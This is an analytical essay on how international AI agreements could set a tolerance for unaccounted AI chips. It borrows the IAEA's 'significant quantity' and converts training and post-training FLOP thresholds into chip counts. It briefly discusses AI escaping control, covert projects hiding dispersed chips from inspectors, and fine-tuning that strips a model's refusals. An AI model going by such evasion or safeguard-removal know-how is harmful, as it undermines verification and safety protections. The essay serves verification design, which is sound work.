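# Which dangerous activity should set the tolerance for unaccounted AI compute

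## What a tolerance for missing AI chips is, and how nuclear safeguards set theirs

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. They fear that such systems could escape human control or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. No such agreement is in force. The drafts differ in what they would ban, but they largely rely on controlling AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers build and run large AI models, to enforce the ban. Inspectors would use production and sales records to learn how many chips exist, find out where they are, and check what their owners do with them. Some chips would remain unaccounted for, meaning that they should exist according to the records but nobody has verified their location or use. The tolerance is the amount of this unaccounted compute that the agreement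 accepts without treating it as a possible violation.

### Why agreements count chips

Chips are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI because they are expensive physical objects that few firms can make. A training method fits in a document and a finished model fits on a few disks, so either can be copied without anything going missing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in chip production in *How to Catch a GPU*: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier AI requires computing power and is likely to rely on it more over time.

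The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs. They measure size in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

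Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue against looking for large data centres instead of individual chips, because a developer can spread one training run over many sites. They give the example of clusters of 5,000 chips each, placed far apart, and think a state that already had the chips could probably hide every cluster. If they are right, the tolerance has to apply to the total number of missing chips, because that total matters more than the size of the largest hidden building.

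### What the chips do

A large AI model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model or train it further. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Post-training is all later work on the weights, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task, or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task and is trained to favour those that score well. Inference means running the finished model to get output from it. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report points out, so the type of a missing chip reveals little about its use.

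The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training new models, and counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training. The lower cap makes sense if a modest amount of further training on an already strong model can be as dangerous as a much larger run from scratch.

### Why the books never balance

An inventory discrepancy is the difference between the number of chips implied by records and the number inspectors can find. The research group Epoch AI found a real one when it tried to trace the world's frontier AI chips from public sources. It could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who analyze Epoch AI's figures, expect that more research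 would trace many of the untraced chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total.

Almost all of this gap could have innocent causes. Nobody has yet had a duty to report, and chips change hands, fail and are scrapped without anyone telling the manufacturer. A government with legal powers and inspectors would find many more chips than a research group with satellite pictures and company filings. But even optimistic plans leave some chips unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed deal between the United States and China whose designers estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. With a stock of 20.2 million, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips.

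So a tolerance of zero would put every party in apparent violation on the first day. It would also make the discrepancy useless as a signal, since an honest country with poor records would look the same as one with a covert project, meaning secret AI development on unaccounted chips. If the tolerance is very generous, a party that knows the number can hide that many chips. Nuclear safeguards are the sensible place to look for a figure in between, because they are the one field where inspectors have faced this problem for half a century.

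### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn material from their power plants and laboratories into bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, and compare the results with the declarations. They also follow up on intelligence about secret sites. The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

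The central number in this system is the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

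These values come from an estimate of what a country would need for its first bomb. The IAEA has cited a 1967 United Nations document as the source, and has explained that the amounts include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing. They are therefore larger than the critical mass, the least material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.1 kg of plutonium, and adding an allowance for losses to roughly that weight gives 8 kg. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a standing group of technical advisers sent the IAEA its recommended numbers in 1977 and called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The group thought safeguards needed four numbers: the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should notice a loss, the probability that they notice it, and the probability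 of a false alarm.

The second of these depends on how fast someone could turn the stolen material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's estimate of this conversion time pessimistically assumes that the secret workshops already exist, the staff have practised on substitute materials, and the rest of the bomb is ready. The target detection times that Cochran reports loosely follow the conversion times.

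| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

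Cochran thinks the conversion times are mostly reasonable. He works out that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which fits the first row. The one-month target puzzles him because a month is longer than a competent bomb-maker would need, yet far too short for diplomatic pressure to work after an alarm is raised.

The IAEA plans for two patterns of theft. A state could take a whole significant quantity at once, or it could take small amounts that add up to one over an accounting period. If it takes small amounts, it can hide the theft in what the agency calls material unaccounted for, the difference that remains in the books because nobody can measure material in pipes and tanks exactly. Chips can be counted, so they don't have quite that kind of measurement error, but their records have gaps that someone taking a few chips at a time could use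 in the same way.

### The dispute over eight kilograms

In 1994 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to roughly an eighth. Their paper, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), called the existing values technically indefensible. They calculated that with only 3 kg of plutonium, the Nagasaki design would still have exploded with a force of about one kiloton, enough to cause severe blast damage over some 40 city blocks. A better design would need about 1 kg for the same yield. They pointed out that the United States had already tested a bomb with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium in 1951, and that it yielded about one kiloton. They proposed new values of 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for uranium-235.

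Cochran and Paine also argued that, even if everyone agreed on the minimum material needed for a weapon, the significant quantity should be considerably lower than that minimum, because a state can divert material from several places at once. This argument applies directly to chips. Cochran and Paine also thought it imprudent to add an allowance for manufacturing losses, because a bomb-maker can recover much of the "lost" material.

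The IAEA's deputy director general, Bruno Pellaud, replied in September 1994. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly over more than 25 years, weighing the mass of material, its isotopic make-up, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had each time found too little reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting any loss, even one below the threshold. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said that the member states set the benchmarks, and that a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections.

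Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium value. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, wanted it lowered to 4 kg at most. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, strongly opposed the change. He said that skilled designers could manage with less material, but that it was not clear terrorists could. Cochran and Paine counter in their report that safeguards also cover countries like Japan and Germany, whose engineers are as good as anyone's.

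Cochran and Paine seem to have had the stronger argument on the physics, given what Kyd conceded, but the 2022 glossary still lists 8 kg and 25 kg. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains why the values are so hard to change. The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it assumes a different adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so this would be a political fight among the states that fund it. Moore also warns against reading the significant quantity as the minimum for a bomb, since it is a planning value for inspections.

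For AI, the tolerance must therefore be below the significant quantity by some margin. Otherwise, several small gaps could together hide a whole covert project. Negotiators should also expect the first number they agree on to last, even after the technical case for it no longer holds.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Baker notes that safeguards concentrate on nuclear material because getting it is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Like these materials, frontier AI chips are hard to make, but they emit nothing distinctive, and they also differ in other ways that matter for setting a tolerance.

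Plutonium has one dangerous use, so an inspector who finds 8 kg missing knows what kind of danger it poses. Someone could use missing chips to train a new model, modify a stolen one, run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers, or run that model for criminals. These activities need very different amounts of computation, so there is no single significant quantity for chips until someone decides which of them the agreement is meant to prevent.

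A weapon also needs a certain mass of material all at once. Cochran and Paine showed that better designs have lowered that mass, but it is roughly fixed for any given design, and a state with half of it cannot make up the rest by waiting. A state with too few chips can make up for the shortage by running them longer, since a thousand chips running for ten months do about as much arithmetic as ten thousand running for one month. The amounts that researchers have assumed for AI agreements therefore include a duration. Baker took 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year as a working assumption about what a serious violation would require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its scope at thousands of chips for multiple months.

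Detection time for nuclear material depends on how long the missing plutonium takes to shape, which is about the same for 16 kg as for 8 kg. With chips, inspectors have half as long if twice as many are missing. A tolerance of, say, 5,000 chips therefore has no definite meaning unless it also specifies how long they might stay missing.

Finally, chips can be reused, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. A covert project that finishes a training run can start another on the same hardware or use it to run the new model. Chips that go missing undetected can therefore be used for as long as they last, which is several years.

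### From FLOP to chips

Because computation is a matter of speed and time, one formula converts any dangerous activity into a number of chips:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds available)

The total FLOP is the amount of computation the activity requires. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real workload achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The seconds available are the time the covert project can run before someone stops it or its result no longer matters.

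Estimates are comparable only if they assume the same chip speed and utilisation. Convenient values are 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100, its approximate speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and 50% utilisation. Scher and colleagues also assume 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate the cost of training runs. With these values, one H100 does 10^15 useful FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day.

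Suppose a job takes 10^25 FLOP and must finish in 100 days, both figures chosen only because they are round. One chip does 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so the job needs 1,157 chips. It would need about 11,600 chips to finish in ten days, or about 317 to finish in a year.

The number of chips depends on these assumptions, but it depends far more on the choice of total FLOP. Cutting utilisation from 50% to 25% doubles the number of chips, and so does using 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about half the speed of 8-bit. A project scattered over many small hidden sites would probably fall below 50% utilisation. Errors of this sort change the result by a factor of two or four. In the four proposals for which Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit on total training compute, the outright prohibition starts somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the lower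 figure in 100 days would take about 116 chips, and reaching the higher one would take about 116,000. These are legal limits, and the compute a covert project would need to become dangerous is a separate question. The answer depends partly on whether danger is measured in absolute terms or against the frontier that the agreement permits.

Four activities are the main candidates for setting the tolerance. If the concern is a state secretly building its own frontier model, the tolerance should be too small for a full pretraining run. A covert project that starts from stolen or openly published weights can skip pretraining, so preventing it requires a lower tolerance, too small for post-training. Those who worry most about AI systems secretly doing AI research would base the tolerance on how many copies must run, and for how long, to make real progress. Others focus on the harm existing models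 can already do in the wrong hands, and would base it on the number of chips needed to run those models at a dangerous scale.

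## The case for frontier pretraining as the standard

A state that wants its own frontier model and has no weights to start from must pretrain one. Pretraining has usually been the largest single job that AI chips do, and it can't be split into separate smaller jobs that yield the same model. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP produce ten models, each weaker than the one a single run of 10^26 FLOP would produce. A covert project with too few chips to finish the larger run in the time available can only train a less capable model. The compute needed for a frontier run is about as close as AI gets to the fixed mass of plutonium in a bomb, which suggests that the number of missing chips should stay below what such a run needs.

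### Why regulators already count training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the general argument for regulating AI by training compute. It covers domestic law, but most of its argument also holds for a treaty. Its main point is that training compute tracks what a model can do. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls in a regular way as pretraining compute rises, a relationship called a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

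Training compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Cheating by using less compute is mostly self-defeating because it generally produces a weaker model.

Governments have already adopted such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 FLOP. The European law suggests including post-training in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute. The largest addition they knew of, excluding a small robotics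 model, was about 14%.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds to pick out models for closer testing. They think compute is too crude a proxy for risk to decide by itself what a developer may do. A tolerance for missing chips fits this advice quite well, because exceeding it would start an investigation. A flat ban above some number of FLOP relies on compute more than they recommend, although they accept precautionary measures that regulators can lift if the measures prove unnecessary.

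### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets such a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to report its training code and data before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The run could use only techniques from an approved list, so that nobody could benefit from algorithms discovered in breach of the agreement's limits on research.

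Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and once trained, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. They also admit that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws don't provide an answer. These laws predict loss, and there is no reliable way to translate a given loss into a capability such as doing AI research unaided. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

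The institute's researchers openly describe their cap as a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. Because they might be wrong, they put the cap far below the frontier. They didn't consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought those models might be close to some dangerous capabilities.

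A cap of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below what several strong models of 2025 took to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for its open model gpt-oss-120B. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. Part of the safety margin allows for delay, because the researchers imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, when better methods would get more capability out of the same compute.

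A year later, academic work would already exceed the cap. In September 2026 Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), 23 billion of them are active at a time, and the model will learn from 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or two and a half times the cap. The chips came from a charitable gift.

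The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant mainly to exempt hobbyists. Scher and colleagues think nobody would cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring the range above it would also show the coalition whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban on research.

The draft's limit of 16 H100e outside monitored facilities follows from these two thresholds. At 10^15 useful FLOP per second each, sixteen chips do 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.2 days, but would need 723 days of uninterrupted running to reach 10^24 FLOP and break the ban. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years; the small difference comes from rounding the chip's speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that a run of two years would be unprecedentedly long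 and that someone might detect it.

Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that few private owners would exceed and that inspectors could enforce. They meet the first aim better than the second. They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The institute acknowledges in its explanation that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. Even so, according to the draft's commentary, the limit might have to drop to 8.

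This limit applies to each site, so it doesn't set a tolerance for the total. Five sites with 16 H100e each would comply, but linked together they could pass 10^24 FLOP in under five months. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work on a job together as one cluster, wherever they are. But inspectors can enforce that rule only on chips they can find, so an agreement also needs a limit on the total compute that may be unaccounted for.

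### How many chips a run takes

The number of missing chips needed for a dangerous training run depends on which run the agreement is meant to prevent. The candidates range from a run at the draft's compute cap to one at the current frontier.

Epoch AI has listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is quite uncertain because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, xAI's public statements about the training were often vague.

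OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about twice as much compute to train as Grok 4. The *New York Times* put its training at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. That figure doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, so the pretraining alone may have been smaller. Other developers may also have done larger runs in 2026 without publishing figures. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a doubling in the 14 months after Grok 4 is well below the trend.

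If a covert project has 180 days, one H100e at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic can do about 1.56 × 10^22 FLOP. The third column of the table is each run's total divided by this figure, and the last two columns show the effect of changing the run length or the utilisation.

| Training compute | Example | H100e for 180 days at 50% utilisation | H100e for 2 years at 50% | H100e for 180 days at 25% |
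|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Cap in the MIRI draft | 64 | 16 | 130 |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | Marin's open model (2026) | 160 | 39 | 320 |
| 10^25 | EU threshold | 640 | 160 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 | Former US threshold | 6,400 | 1,600 | 13,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | 32,000 | 7,900 | 64,000 |
| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 64,000 | 16,000 | 130,000 |

These numbers are roughly consistent with what developers have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. These were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so OpenAI had at least 250,000 H100e. At 50% utilisation, they would do 10^27 FLOP in about 46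 days. A covert project with no product to launch could use a quarter of the chips and take four times as long.

Real utilisation may well be below 50%. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs for about three months. If he means H100s, each would achieve about a third of its 8-bit speed. A project that hides its chips at many sites would probably have even lower utilisation, and the 25% column is a reasonable guess for it. The same column fits a project that trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

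Low utilisation would justify a higher tolerance, but longer runs would justify a lower one. Epoch AI calculates that commercial runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and faster chips and overtake one who started earlier. This reasoning is much weaker under an agreement that restricts research and tracks every new chip. A covert project that gains little by waiting might well run for two years if it thought it could stay hidden, and it would then need only a quarter as many chips as for a 180-day run. A 180-day run therefore looks too short an assumption when planning for a long halt, but it fits better if inspectors are likely to find a hidden site within months.

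An agreement would also have to specify how to count compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100e by speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the MIRI draft defines it by speed in 16-bit. The two definitions agree for an H100 but give different values for a chip that is relatively fast in only one of the formats. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a project can't double its allowance by switching to 8-bit.

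### Which run should set the number

In the table, the number of chips needed to break the cap and the number needed to repeat frontier pretraining differ by a factor of a thousand. Either could serve as a pretraining standard, but they guard against different things.

The smaller number, 64 H100e, is what a state would need to break the draft's rule within 180 days. By the institute's own assessment in late 2025, that wouldn't give the state a dangerous model. The largest known run was already 500 times the cap, so if that assessment was right, a dangerous run with the methods of the time took more than 32,000 H100e for 180 days. A significant quantity has to be enough for the dangerous activity, so the larger number is the better starting point. The best argument for the smaller one is that a cap means little if any party can break it unnoticed, and that a run at the cap might become dangerous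 while the agreement was in force.

A tolerance based on the frontier also has a practical advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that 100,000 chips performing a 10^26 FLOP training run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips performing a 10^24 FLOP run. Even so, the largest figure in the table is less than half of the roughly 300,000 chips that Plan A expects to remain untraced in the United States and China.

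A tolerance based on frontier pretraining also rises with the frontier, which is awkward. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, more than 20 times a month. If negotiators had based the tolerance on Grok 4 in 2025 and updated it for GPT-6 Astra, it would have doubled, although nothing had made 32,000 missing chips any safer. They would do better to choose a particular training run as the benchmark and keep it.

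### Is a limit of 16 chips too strict?

One reader made essentially this complaint when the institute presented its proposal online. Assuming that the largest runs used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the reader calculated that 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to complete one. Runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, so a limit this tight seemed unnecessary to the reader, who suggested 64 H100s instead. Those would take about 50 years to match such a run even with algorithms ten times as efficient.

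One author replied that the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP largely explained the disagreement, and suggested assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the reader's figure to about 990 years.

The arithmetic supports the author's diagnosis. The reader's run is 500 times as large as the cap, and 990 years is about 500 times as long as two years. The reader's 64 chips are also exactly the number the table gives for breaking the cap in 180 days, so anyone who accepts a cap of 10^24 FLOP has good reason to reject a limit of 64. Someone who thinks only a frontier-size run is dangerous has little reason to insist on 16. Memory strengthens the reader's case, as another commenter noted. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, and training a model the size of Marin's would normally take several times that.

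But the reader's allowance for better algorithms was small. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold gain takes about two years, and the reader was planning for 50 years. The reader seems right that 16 chips were no threat with the methods of 2025, but the case for such a low limit depends on how much methods would improve while the agreement was in force.

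### What a pretraining standard misses

The table counts only the run that produces the final model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took roughly 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, so the first developer to reach a given frontier would need far more chips than the table shows. A follower can reproduce the result with a fraction of the original computing because it can skip most of the experiments and failed attempts. Inspectors should assume that a covert project is such a follower, much as the IAEA assumes that a bomb-maker's secret workshops are already built. The omission therefore matters little for a project that repeats a known run, but much more for one that secretly goes beyond the known frontier.

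The size of the training run may also no longer rank models correctly. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have worried about the wrong model. OpenAI then went back to a much larger run for GPT-6 Astra, so scale evidently still helps, but it is no longer the only way to make a model much better.

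Heim and Koessler leave fine-tuning out of their compute count partly because it uses so little, around 1% of pretraining compute. Yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Leaving out the 1% is harmless for a regulator who wants to know which companies are building large models, but it is a serious gap in a tolerance for unaccounted compute, because the chips needed for one frontier pretraining run could do this work many times over.

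A covert project also doesn't need to pretrain if it already has a model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using these models, which is why their draft has the separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Larger models are also becoming common. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Most of their developers keep the weights secret, but a state that stole a model's weights would have the result of pretraining without needing the chips for it.

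Frontier pretraining is the right standard only if the feared capability requires a stronger base model than any that a covert project could download or steal. The project would then have to do its own pretraining run, and a run at least as large as GPT-6 Astra's would need 64,000 H100e or more for 180 days. If existing weights are a good enough starting point, a state could develop the capability with far fewer chips.

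## The case for post-training on stolen or open models as the standard

A covert project that starts from open or stolen weights needs only enough compute to make an existing model more dangerous. It could teach the model new skills or train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Teaching new skills can take thousands of times as much compute as removing refusals, so the number of chips that can go unaccounted for depends heavily on which change the agreement is meant to prevent.

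### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model behaves, such as how closely it follows instructions, though it can also teach skills that the training examples demonstrate. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, so the model can find solutions that nobody has shown it.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3, without fine-tuning it first. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model was the same throughout, so the whole gain came from post-training.

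The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained the final model, R1, by alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, an early version of R1 scored 71.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero, but only 59.0% on the AIME. A round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 74.0% and left the instruction score almost unchanged. More fine-tuning, on a broad set of examples that included software engineering, raised the score on a code-editing test from 25.6 to 44.8.

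Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safety work. Guo and colleagues warn that anyone can fine-tune a public model further, which may weaken its protections.

### The limit of 10^23 FLOP

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, to address this problem. The 16 H100e that the draft allows outside monitored facilities would reach that limit in about 72 days at 10^15 useful FLOP per second each. A single server with eight H100s would take 145 days. The same 16 chips would need two years for an illegal pretraining run, so the limit on unmonitored sites does much less to prevent illegal post-training.

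These times are probably too short for reinforcement learning, because they are based on 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to inference, as the model generates attempts, and inference tends to leave chips waiting for data. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's 16-bit speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. At 5–20%, an H100 would do only 0.5 to 2 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and the 16 chips would need between one and four years to reach 10^23 FLOP. To reach it in 180 days, a covert project would need between 32 and 130 H100e, compared with about six under the standard formula.

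Memory is an obstacle for very small clusters here too. Stored at one byte each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would fill more than half the memory of 16 H100s, and training would need more memory beyond that.

It is also unclear why the limit should be 10^23. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained its thresholds, it argued at length for the 10^24 cap on new training but did not separately derive the post-training limit. It acknowledged many uncertainties about how post-training compute affects performance. Measurements of the compute used in post-training are a better guide to where the limit should be.

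### What post-training has cost

The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) itemises the training costs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed.) Training R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours on the same cluster, and producing the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older chips with a smaller model.

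At the utilisation Epoch AI assumes, 147,000 chip-hours come to between 2.6 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft's limit would probably have allowed that much post-training, which gave DeepSeek a model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models. The post-training would still have needed approval, which a covert project would not seek. The work would take 34 chips 180 days.

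Fine-tuning alone takes far less compute. DeepSeek's main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, one pass takes about 10^21 FLOP. This is a hundredth of the draft's limit and about 0.03% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. One H100 could do it in a few months even at low utilisation, if memory were no obstacle.

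The largest public experiment on reinforcement learning is more recent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's Blackwell chips to find out how performance grows with compute. Most of their experiments trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and their longest run took 100,000 chip-hours. They found that performance on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

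R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of training compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, it closely predicted the second half.

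In one of their comparisons, B was about 2 for the training recipe they recommend. With that value, a project gets 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. If a dangerous skill followed a similar curve, a tolerance would have to be near or below C_mid to make much difference. Cutting it from 100 to 50 times C_mid would barely reduce the gain a project could get.

Frontier developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did in its early runs. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so DeepSeek could have increased it 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. They add that OpenAI increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

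By 2026, at least one company had used more compute to further train an open model than the original developer had used to train it. The programming tool company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one kind of task, the model was rewarded for rewriting a feature that the developers had removed from a working program. Cursor puts the additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of the model's total compute. If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's work, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot did. The 85% includes continued pretraining on code, but the MIRI draft would count all of it as post-training because the base model already existed.

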